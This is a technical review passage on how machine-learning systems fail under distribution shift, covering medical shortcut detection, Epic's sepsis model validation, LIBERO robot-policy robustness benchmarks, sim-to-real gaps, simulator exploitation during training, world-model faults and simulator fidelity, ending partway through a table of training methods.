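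Developers can look for some shortcuts in a dataset before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 paper, describes detectors, models that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detector can separate the ill patients from the healthy ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can find only shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

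### Sepsis alerts in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). At the low end, the model was slightly worse than guessing. One suspected cause was its use of antibiotic treatment as an input. A doctor who gives antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a prediction based on that treatment may come too late to help.

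Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, according to the company, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each system began using it. To compare the health systems, they set the alarm threshold at each so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

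| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The new version's AUCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests.

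The model had practical problems that these AUCs don't reflect. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. At every site, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients never developed sepsis. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next four hours. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores for them. That removed 30 percent of Michigan's cases, so the model caught only about 42 percent of all the sepsis there.

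Not all of the differences between sites reflect brittleness. The typical visit lasted about a day in Michigan and Oregon but about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth. A model can probably distinguish septic patients from the others more easily when most of the others go home the same day, which may partly explain the higher AUCs at those two sites.

All four hospitals had tuned the model on their own records, so Wong and colleagues measured how a locally tuned model did on later patients, not how it would do in an unfamiliar hospital. A hospital needs that result before relying on the model, but it does not show that one model can work everywhere. Epic had also changed the type of model and fixed earlier faults, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local tuning.

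Epic's other tools have a similar record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined results from outside tests of five of the company's models, including ones that predict deterioration, readmission and missed appointments. The models' AUCs were lower than Epic's own figures and varied widely between studies.

### Twenty-two changes to a robot's task

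Robotics researchers often test on LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with a standard set of household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They mostly test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The best succeed in well over 90 percent of ordinary LIBERO runs.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on 40 tasks under 22 changes. Ten changes altered the camera images, for example by blurring them or covering part of the view. Four altered the instruction, three altered the arm's report of its own position, three interfered with its movements, and two altered the objects in the scene. They applied each change to every task at three strengths and ran each combination with five random seeds. Each model therefore completed 13,200 altered runs and 200 unaltered runs for comparison, for a total of 93,800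 runs across the seven models.

Every altered run had an unaltered partner with the same task and starting state, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not distort the comparison. The researchers then calculated a retention ratio for each model:

retention ratio = success rate with changes / success rate without changes

The table gives all figures in percent.

| Model | Without changes | With changes | Retention ratio |
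|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

The ratio accounts for different starting points. UniVLA lost 39 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 44, but UniVLA started with a lower success rate and kept a smaller share of it. The ratio is misleading on its own because a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time with or without changes has a perfect ratio but fails too often to be useful.

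These averages can hide complete failure under a single change. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time under 21 changes and never under the other one still averages 57 percent. When the researchers added one irrelevant clause to an otherwise unchanged instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 0.5 percent and AVA-VLA's fell to 1.5 percent. The other five models retained at least 60 percent of their success. Under motion blur, the models retained 46 percent of their success on average, but UniVLA retained 2 percent and TBD-VLA retained 69 percent.

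Testing each change at three strengths shows how the failures develop. Some declines were gradual, like those Lohn found with altered photographs. All seven models got steadily worse as the delay before each movement grew from one step to five, and at five steps they kept between 16 and 45 percent of their original success rate. Under motion blur, π0.5 succeeded 65 percent of the time at the mildest setting, 34.5 percent at the middle setting and 0.5 percent at the strongest. UniVLA had already fallen to 4 percent at the mildest setting.

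The overall score gives all 22 changes equal weight, and nearly half of them affect the images. A developer whose robot receives its commands over a slow network would want to give delay more weight, so the separate results are more useful to that developer than the ranking.

There is also reason to doubt the size of the overall loss. Even at its mildest setting, every change lowered π0.5's success rate by at least 21 points, including a level of image compression that most people would barely notice. Slight and severe changes in brightness both lowered it by about 23 points. Stranger still, one irrelevant object on the table reduced its success rate to 75.5 percent, but five reduced it only to 93 percent.

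Part of the loss may come from how the researchers ran the altered tests. They stopped every run after 220 steps, whereas *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 520 for LIBERO's longest tasks. The limit can't be the whole explanation if it also applied to the unaltered runs, as Chen and colleagues report. Comparing different changes, or different strengths of the same change, is safer than relying on the drop from the unaltered score.

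### Camera positions and ignored instructions

An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that success rates fell most when the camera moved or the robot arm started in a different pose. The model π0 succeeded in 94.2 percent of ordinary runs, but in 15.8 percent with a different camera view and 6.6 percent with a different starting pose. The paper calls such changes modest, though some doubled the camera's distance.

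A second camera on the robot's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT cope with changes in the main camera's view. It succeeded in 59.7 percent of runs under those changes, compared with 16.8 percent for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper and the object stays much the same wherever the main camera is.

Rewording the instructions did much less harm, because the models had learned which movement went with which scene and the wording hardly mattered. When Fei and colleagues gave the models no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks of picking up one object, and its success rate fell significantly only on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero and the models tended to carry out the original task.

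An unfamiliar instruction can evidently still disrupt such a model's movements, even if a familiar one does little to direct them. The irrelevant clause in LIBERO-MOR almost completely stopped OpenVLA-OFT, the same kind of model that did so well with no instruction.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. If one change leaves a model 80 percent of its success and another leaves 70 percent, the two together would leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent if their effects were independent. The model consistently kept less of its success than this rule predicts. Their measure, the covariance between the two changes among successful runs, is negative in such cases. A new building may alter the lighting, the camera position and the background together, so tests of one change at a time will tend to understate the loss there.

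### Hardware faults

Some faults do not show in the camera images. The arm may turn slightly off course because its calibration has drifted, or carry out commands too strongly. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under 11 changes to a simulated robot's hardware, each at five strengths, in 881,500 runs. Some changes, such as a moved camera, altered the images, while others altered only the arm's movement or its position readings.

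Across the eight models that ran every suite, success fell from 93.2 percent to 91.4 percent under the mildest changes, 76.7 percent under moderate ones and 50.9 percent under the strongest. Even a mild change could sharply reduce success on particular tasks. Moving the main camera by five degrees and slightly changing its distance cut the success rate of one model, X-VLA, from 97.8 to 37.6 percent on the tasks of putting an object in a basket, but did not lower it on another set of tasks.

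Changing how often the robot receives commands was among the most damaging faults. The models had learned to control an arm that takes 20 commands a second. At five a second, their average success rate fell to about 15 percent. Cui and colleagues had predicted that this fault would be mild.

The researchers then traced the cause. At 20 commands a second, the arm completes only about 17 percent of each requested movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to request more movement than they need. At five a second, the arm completes about 64 percent, so these larger requests make it overshoot. In one replayed sequence, it moved 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. The models also plan several movements from a single observation of the scene. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight, which take 0.4 seconds at the normal rate and 1.6 seconds at the slow one. When the researchers gave it a new observation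 after every two movements, its success rate rose from about 10 percent of its normal level to about 80 percent. Giving it four times as long to finish helped much less.

A controlled test is fair only if the task is still possible after the change. For the calibration fault, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with a correction for the error. These replays succeeded about as often as they did without the fault, so a controller that knew about the error could have done the tasks. For the camera changes, they checked whether the necessary objects were still in view, and found that in about 5 percent of those runs at least one object never appeared.

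The large number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. The middle strength had 168,000 runs, and treating them as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 76.5 to 76.9 percent. But those runs repeat the same 40 tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the interval widened to between 74.2 and 78.9 percent. LIBERO-MOR also uses 40 LIBERO tasks, so the same caution applies to its figures.

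The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for errors in the arm's reported position. In Chen and colleagues' test, random errors of typically 1 cm and 5 degrees cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5 to 52 percent. In Cui and colleagues' test, errors of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees left it at about 96 percent. Cui and colleagues saw a large drop only when they fed the errors to the controller that moves the arm, which reduced success to 47 percent at 2 cm. Chen and colleagues describe their errors as affecting only the information the model receives, so the conflict remains unexplained.

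Neither benchmark shows how often these faults occur. Cui and colleagues chose the fault strengths themselves and do not claim that they match the drift of real equipment, so a buyer would also need maintenance records.

### A test on a real arm

LIBERO-MOR, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG all run in the same simulator, so the percentages may be quite different on real equipment.

In one experiment with a real robot arm, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained three models to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. All three did these tasks almost perfectly. When the researchers then asked for the banana to be rotated, the established models π0.5 and OTTER failed, although their training had included both the banana and the rotation. The researchers' own model, which handles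 the object and the skill separately, succeeded.

No training example combined the banana with rotation, so a list of the pairs in the training data would have revealed this gap. This test is much narrower than taking a robot to an unfamiliar kitchen, where furniture, lighting and objects would all be new. The failure still matters to a buyer, because no developer can demonstrate every skill on every object.

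### Whether broader training data is the cure

The obvious remedy for all these failures is to train on more varied data. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data often rise together, which is one argument for this remedy. If that holds, developers can keep improving their models in the usual way and expect them to become more robust.

The robot results partly support this. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5 percent of ordinary runs and 15.6 percent of altered ones, while the improved OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1 and 69.6 percent. But π0-FAST did better than π0 on the altered tasks despite a lower ordinary score (85.5 percent versus 94.2). In LIBERO-RIG, five models had ordinary scores within one point of each other, yet their averages under hardware changes ranged from 71 to 85 percent. X-VLA had the best ordinary score of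 all but the lowest average of the five. An ordinary score can therefore help a buyer rule out poor models but is little help in choosing among good ones.

Some evidence also suggests that broad pretraining, which means training a model on a large and varied collection of data before teaching it a particular job, makes models more robust. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, the heavily pretrained BiT beat ResNet-50 throughout. Fei and colleagues credit diverse training for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST, but in their own results π0's performance fell more than any other model's when the arm's starting pose changed. Its successor π0.5 had the best overall score in both LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG, but the models differ in design as well as in training data, so the data may not be the reason.

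Fei and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and its score with changed camera views from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. They made the training runs with the same automated process that produced the test, so the model had already trained on the kinds of change it would face, though they describe the result as robustness to unseen variations.

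In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with and without this extra training, so their results can show whether the improvement extends further. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

| Change | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Main camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Main camera's field of view | 87.4 | 92.2 |
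| Wrist camera moved | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Calibration error | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Control rate | 66.1 | 65.3 |

The extra training had moved the main camera but not the wrist camera, and the model improved only when tested with the main camera moved. It had learned to handle particular changes, and a benchmark limited to the main camera would have made it look robust in general.

Lee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained a small model, with 0.9 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Plus's own training suites. It scored between 80.7 and 90.8 percent on the four parts of the test, beating models about eight times its size. When they removed reworded instructions from the training data, the model's score on reworded instructions fell by 12.3 points, while its scores on the other six kinds of change stayed the same.

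More data can also introduce a new shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists patient positioning and text on the image among the shortcuts that X-ray models learn, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. Adding a second hospital to the training data let Zech and colleagues' network exploit the difference in pneumonia rates, which inflated its score on those two hospitals. Yet it also had the best score in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the improvement there could be due to chance.

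On this evidence, varied data is worth collecting for changes that developers can foresee, but a better score after training on it does not show that the system will cope with other changes. Developers can test for that by leaving one kind of change out of the training data and scoring the system on it separately, as happened by accident with the wrist camera in LIBERO-RIG. A buyer comparing two models that look robust should ask each supplier which of the test's changes also appeared in training.

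## Finding where a simulator differs from the physical world

The LIBERO results all come from one simulator, so they are only as reliable as its physics. A developer who wants to test or train in simulation has to find the simulator's errors and work out which matter for the task.

### Formulas for the gaps

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the reality gap from the difference in how well one policy does in simulation and in reality. A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into actions. The reality gap consists mainly of a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap concerns what actions cause:

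dynamics gap = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is an action, and T gives the probability of each possible next state. D is any measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur in reality. The tester puts the real world and the simulator in the same state, takes the same action in each and compares what happens next. If a push moves a real cup 3 cm and a simulated one 4 cm, and D is the distance between the two results, that push contributes 1 cm to the average.

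The perception gap makes the same comparison for sensors:

perception gap = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

where O gives the probability of each possible sensor reading in state s. The performance gap compares the results of a single policy π:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the only reward is one point for success and the discount is negligible, J is the success rate, so a policy that succeeds in 90 percent of simulated runs and 70 percent of real ones has a gap of 20 points.

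A large reality gap does not always cause a performance gap. For example, simulated walls can be the wrong colour without affecting a robot that steers by distance measurements alone. A small performance gap, like a high retention ratio, does not prove that a policy is good, so developers also have to track real-world performance.

### What simulators leave out

Engineers leave some physics out of simulators to save computation, and contact causes the most trouble. When two real surfaces touch, they deform, friction changes with speed, and they may stick, slip or separate. Many simulators reduce this to a few points of contact with springs between them, so a simulated gripper can hold an object that would slip from a real one. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites MuJoCo, a common simulator that lets objects overlap slightly to keep the calculation smooth. This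 is harmless in many tasks, but in close-fitting assembly it can let a part slide into a hole where the real part would jam.

Most robot simulators also treat objects and the robot's own limbs as perfectly rigid, whereas a real sponge squashes and a loaded arm bends. A policy trained on rigid objects may behave unpredictably with soft ones. *PhyVisGen* (2026) compares a real soft gripper with a simulated one making the same movements. The researchers took the gripper's outlines from the two wrist-camera views and divided the area covered by both outlines by the area covered by at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. Their own simulator, which models deformation, reproduced the gripper's shape closely, while Isaac Sim, a widely used alternative, left much larger areas of mismatch. The test doesn't measure force, so a simulated gripper could match the real one's outline and still press too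 hard.

Simulated sensors often have the wrong kind of noise. Many simulators add a fresh random error to each reading, but real errors persist from one reading to the next and depend on distance, temperature and the surface in view. If each distance reading is typically wrong by 5 mm, averaging 100 readings reduces the typical error to 0.5 mm when the errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all when every reading has the same error. A policy that learned to smooth out independent noise may therefore fail on a real sensor.

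Simulated motors tend to respond instantly and exactly. Real motors take time to build up force, their gears have some play, and very small commands may produce no movement. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre a second is 5 cm further along than the policy expects. This makes movement jerky or unstable, especially at speed. Cui and colleagues' simulated arm overshot for a related reason when it received commands at a quarter of the usual rate.

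Messages between a robot's computers also arrive promptly in simulation, whereas real networks delay and lose some of them. Many robots slow to a safe halt when messages stop arriving, but simulators almost never include this behaviour. A policy may therefore have to control a robot that has stopped partway through a movement, which never happened in training.

Simulated people usually follow preset paths and react in simple ways. If they always step aside, a robot can learn to drive straight at them. Nobody has an accurate model of how people behave around robots, so faster computers would not solve this.

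### What is hard to measure and what is chaotic

Other errors would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody knows the right values to put into the simulator. The friction of a particular tabletop and the exact distribution of mass in an arm are hard to measure, and manufacturers often keep their motor-control software secret. Some values also change with use, as joints wear, loosen and start to vibrate. A simulator that matched a new robot may not match the same robot a year later.

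How much a drop in battery voltage affects a robot depends on the task. The voltage falls under load and varies with the battery's age and temperature. A motor's maximum torque, or turning force, depends directly on the voltage it receives, so a 10 percent drop in voltage reduces maximum torque by about 10 percent. A slow walk may not need the lost torque, but a jump that uses the motors' full strength will fall short.

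In chaotic phenomena, such as turbulent air around a drone, tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes have little in common. If a difference doubles every tenth of a second, 0.01 mm becomes about 10 mm in one second. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would keep a prediction accurate for only a third of a second longer.

Even a perfect model cannot reproduce a particular chaotic run, but a good one can predict how often a drone will drift more than 10 cm off course. Testers should therefore compare the spread of results over many simulated runs with the spread over many physical runs. Developers can reduce other errors by adding missing physics to the simulator or by measuring unknown physical values, a process called system identification.

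### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train policies in simulation, tries many variations of a policy and keeps changes that earn more reward. If a simulator error makes a behaviour earn more reward than it would in the physical world, training will tend to keep that behaviour.

Choosing the policy that scores best in simulation is enough to make its score misleading. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies that all succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error that is typically 5 percentage points. The top-scoring policy will seem to succeed about 66 percent of the time. With only ten candidates, it would seem to succeed about 58 percent of the time, so a longer search makes the simulated score more misleading.

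Errors in a simulator's physics are more dangerous than random errors because a policy can learn to trigger them repeatedly. The dynamics gap is a poor indicator of this danger because it averages over states and actions that occur in reality, while a policy in training can spend much of its time in states that only the simulator allows.

*IndustReal* (2023) documents the problem in robotic assembly, where simulated parts can sink into each other. A policy can earn reward by using this overlap to insert a peg into a hole, but real parts cannot overlap. The researchers measured the deepest overlap in every attempt and compared three ways of training a policy for this task. The first ignored the overlap, the second discarded attempts in which it exceeded 1 mm, and the third did the same and also used the depth of overlap to weight the reward from the remaining attempts. The third method was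 best at both avoiding overlap and learning the task.

Navigation policies have also exploited simulators. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kadian and colleagues on policies that took shortcuts through spaces a robot should not be able to enter.

*Physical AI* recommends rerunning a sample of successful attempts with shorter time steps, stricter accuracy settings or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds. This quick check is best done before generating a large dataset, since otherwise thousands of examples may contain the same false success. It finds errors in the calculation but not missing physics. For example, if the designer forgot to give a drawer a latch, the drawer will open easily at any time step.

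### How small errors grow

A robot acts many times a second, and each action starts from wherever the previous one left it. Let b be the new error added at each step and g the factor by which the existing error changes:

error after the next step = g × current error + b

With b = 0.5 mm and no error at the start, the total after 100 steps depends mostly on g.

| What happens to existing error at each step | Error after 100 steps |
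|---|---|
| Shrinks by 5 percent | 1 cm |
| Stays the same | 5 cm |
| Grows by 2.5 percent | 22 cm |
| Grows by 5 percent | 1.3 m |

In the last case, halving the new error at each step would still leave a total error of 65 cm, but halving the growth rate would reduce it to 22 cm. A policy that corrects itself can therefore work with a fairly inaccurate simulator, but one that gets worse as it drifts off course needs a very accurate one.

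Policies that learn by copying an expert often get worse in this way because the expert's examples seldom show how to recover from a mistake. *Physical AI* gives the worst-case result that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, its expected extra cost over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε.

If the first mistake ruins every later step, the expected loss is about T²ε/2, because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and ruins about half of them on average. With ε = 0.001, that is 5 steps out of 100, or 20 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the loss. If the policy could always recover within ten steps, the loss would be at most about one step in 100 and two in 200. Developers can teach the policy to recover by having the expert label the right action in situations that the policy's own mistakes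 lead to.

### A procedure for finding the fault

A difference between simulated and real success rates shows that something is wrong but not what to fix. *Physical AI* gives a separate test for each of four possible faults in the simulator: wrong physics, wrong sensor readings, too narrow a range of situations, and the wrong definition of success.

To test the physics, the engineer records a sequence of commands, sends it to both the real robot and the simulated one from the same starting position, and compares their movements. The commands should be fixed in advance, because a policy would react to the first small difference by issuing different commands, and the two runs would soon have little in common.

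Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, compared a simulated robot with a 33-second recording of a person operating a real two-armed robot. They had not used the recording to tune the simulated robot's mechanics or motor settings, so it was a fair test of both. The typical error in position ranged from 0.006 to 0.035 radians, depending on the joint. The larger figure is about two degrees, which at a shoulder joint would move a gripper 70 cm away by about 2.5 cm. That might be acceptable for carrying a box but not for inserting a plug. The torques, which the researchers estimated from motor current, typically differed by 0.7 to 4.0 newton metres.

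The recorded movements have to strain the robot enough to reveal the simulator's important faults. Slow movements through empty air show little about how quickly the motors respond, and a grasp that never slips shows little about friction. Different combinations of motor strength and load can produce nearly the same movement, so a close match between simulated and recorded movements does not prove that every value in the simulator is right.

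For the sensors, the engineer puts the simulated and real robots in matching positions, compares their readings and measures how long each reading takes to arrive. Chua and colleagues found sensor differences when they used Spot, a four-legged robot, to test a program that searches buildings for objects. The simulated depth camera worked up to 5 m away, but the real one was usable only up to about 3 m. The real camera also failed to detect a glass office wall. In two trials the program planned a route through the glass, and an operator had to stop Spot before it reached the wall.

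The next step is to sort the failures by condition. Spot found its target in 45.5 percent of 66 real-world trials, compared with 53.9 percent in the earlier simulated test. It succeeded in 18 of 24 trials with large objects such as fridges, 7 of 24 with medium ones such as microwaves, and 5 of 18 with small ones such as whiteboard markers. The simulated test had included only large and medium objects, and Spot's real-world success rate for those was 52 percent. The addition of small objects could therefore explain most of the difference.

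Chance could also explain it, because a success rate from 66 trials has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The building was different too, with long corridors and a large laboratory instead of household rooms. Chua and colleagues calculated an adjusted rate of 50.8 percent by leaving out the two glass-wall trials and five in which Spot entered an off-limits area. The off-limits areas were a rule of the experiment, so there is a case for excluding those five trials, but a real-world test is meant to find differences like the glass walls.

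The last test is whether a simulated success would count as one in reality. A simulator may record an insertion as successful when the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Engineers can catch such cases by comparing a sample of simulated successes with the outcome the customer needs.

*Physical AI* describes a hypothetical robot that opens office drawers. At one site, the real robot approaches and grasps the handle correctly, but the drawer stalls when the robot pulls. In a simulated copy of the site, the approach and grasp look the same, but the drawer opens easily. The error is probably in the simulated drawer, not in the robot's vision or grip. The engineers measure the force of a real pull and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacked. They add both, retrain the policy, and test it on other drawers, including some at other sites,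 because success on the original drawer would not show that the repair works elsewhere.

### Faults of world models

A world model is a learned simulator. It uses recent sensor data, usually video, and the robot's planned actions to predict what the sensors will show next. Developers can use one where the physics is too hard to write down, but its errors are harder to trace because they are spread across millions or billions of learned numbers. In an ordinary simulator, an engineer can usually trace an error to a wrong value, a missing mechanism or a setting.

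Objects can vanish because many such models keep no list of what is in the scene. When a robot's arm completely hides a cup, the model has to carry the cup over from earlier frames. If it fails, the table may be empty when the arm moves away. Models have become better at this, and Genie 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, can keep a generated world consistent for several minutes.

A model can also show the result of a contact that never happened, such as a cup rising with a gripper that did not touch it. A likely cause is that training recordings of skilled demonstrations contain few failures, so a model trained on them tends to predict that actions succeed. PlayWorld, a 2026 project, instead trains its model on robots' unscripted play, which includes slips, collisions and near misses.

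This optimism distorts comparisons between policies. Suppose a world model predicts every real success correctly but also predicts success for half of all real failures. A policy that succeeds 50 percent of the time in the real world will score 75 percent in the model, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time will score 90 percent. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 15, so a buyer would underestimate how much better the second policy is.

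*Physical AI* describes these faults but gives no rates for vanishing objects or false contacts. It does report results for a related technology, AI agents that watch a video and write code to rebuild the scene in an ordinary simulator. On Video2World, a 2026 benchmark with 222 such problems, the best of nine agent systems had a task success rate of 25.5 percent, compared with 58.8 percent for reconstructions made with human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered object shapes more accurately than any other agent but reached only 10.7 percent, so accurate shapes are apparently not enough to make a scene usable for the task. In another test, on scans of indoor rooms, GPT-6 Astra left 24 pairs of furniture items overlapping, while a specialised system left none.

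Some evidence suggests that real data can make a world model more useful. VLAW, another 2026 method, refines a world model with recordings of a policy's real runs, then trains the policy further on runs that the model generates. Its developers report that real-world success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy and by 11.6 percent over a policy trained further on only the successful real runs. These gains are evidence that the generated runs helped, but they do not measure how many physical errors those runs contained.

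A tester can measure a world model's errors directly by setting aside recordings of real failures. The tester gives the model the opening frames and commands from each recording and counts how often it predicts a success, loses an object or shows a false contact. The tester can also check the predictions by rerunning the same actions in a physics simulator, though the simulator may be wrong about the contact too.

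### Whether more fidelity is better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found a case where making a simulator more realistic did not solve the problems caused by its errors. They trained policies in two kinds of simulation to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings. The detailed kind calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple kind left out the legs and, once a second, moved the robot straight to the position its commanded speed implied.

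The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training. The policies trained in simple simulation reached the goal every time. Those trained in detailed simulation succeeded in 40 percent of runs if trained in Habitat and about 67 percent if trained in iGibson. The iGibson policies had succeeded in only 20 percent of simulated runs of the same routes, so simulation can also make a policy look worse than it is. Each set of 15 runs consisted of five routes repeated with three copies of the policy. This is a small sample, but the researchers found a similar advantage for simple training in simulated tests on 1,100 routes.

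One reason was that simple simulation ran faster. In a comparison using another robot, it provided 500 million steps of practice in three days, while detailed simulation provided 50 million in seven. The other reason was that policies overfit to details of the simulated physics. A policy trained in Habitat's detailed simulation succeeded in 49.8 percent of runs there but 22.3 percent in iGibson's, even though both use the same physics engine.

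The result depends on whether "fidelity" means how much physics a simulation contains or how accurate it is. The detailed simulation contained more physics, but it could not model Spot's walking accurately because the manufacturer's control software is secret. The simple simulation left walking out, and the manufacturer's software controlled it on the real robot. Truong and colleagues recorded the difference between commanded and actual speed 6,000 times on the real Spot and included similar errors in training. This produced their most efficient routes, raising a path-efficiency score from 83.2 to 88.8 percent. They accept that walking and delicate work with the hands need accurate physics.

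Later work supports simulator fidelity in some respects. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) argues that realistic images are crucial and cites losses of up to 24 to 30 percent when policies move to real robots, though differences in contact and surroundings also contribute to such losses. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model entirely in simulation and ran more than 10,000 real-world trials across all their experiments. More realistic images improved success in the real world, but going beyond a medium setting, which already simulated the paths of light rays, added little.

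Realistic physics helped Jin and colleagues' model less than realistic images did. To test the effect of physics, they set gravity, friction and bounciness to fairly extreme values. The result therefore shows that badly wrong physics does some harm, but not how much a developer would gain by improving physics that is already reasonable.

A 2025 study of pushing an object across a table, which *Physical AI* summarises, found the opposite order, with narrowing the physics gap mattering more than improving the images. A modest visual difference between simulated and real data even helped. The two results may be compatible, because the pushing study included real examples in the training data, from which its policies probably learned what real scenes look like, while Jin and colleagues used none. The path of a pushed object also depends heavily on friction.

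Varied simulated scenes can be more useful than one close copy of a real scene. In another experiment that *Physical AI* describes, policies trained on many varied versions of a real scene succeeded in 90 percent of runs in the original, compared with 25 percent for policies trained on one faithful copy. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) uses many automatically generated scenes for testing, and warns that even minor differences between a simulated copy and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by improving its simulated score. Neither case shows that inaccuracy itself helps, since the varied scenes also gave the policies a wider range of situations.

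*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a simple simulator and an accurate one in turn. It argues that realistic motor limits can prevent a large robot from learning at all. When a robot's dimensions double, the stiffness its joints need to hold a position rises 16-fold, but its motors' maximum torque rises only eightfold, so the random movements that begin reinforcement learning reach the motors' limits sooner.

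The researchers first trained a walking policy for Apollo, a humanoid robot, in a simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the resulting movements in an accurate simulator that they had checked against the real robot. The second policy ran on Apollo without further training. This is one example from a position paper, which gives no figures for how the policy would have performed without the first stage. The method still needs an accurate simulator for the final stage.

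Even tasks that depend on contact don't always need a perfect simulation. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on a simulated six-sided peg succeeded in 95 percent of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not trained on. The policy responds to the forces it measures as the parts touch, which probably lets it correct errors that would cause a robot relying on position alone to fail.

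## Training on synthetic data

To train a policy that still works in reality, a developer who knows where a simulator is wrong can measure the real system and correct the simulator, learn a correction from recordings, vary the simulation so widely that reality falls within the variation, or mix real examples into the training data. Most projects combine several of these methods. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first reducing the reality gap as far as possible, then training the policy to cope with the rest, and finally adjusting the simulator and retraining after a real-world test.

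| Method | When it suits | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | The simulator has the right physics but the wrong values | Recordings of the robot following set commands | Cannot supply missing physics |
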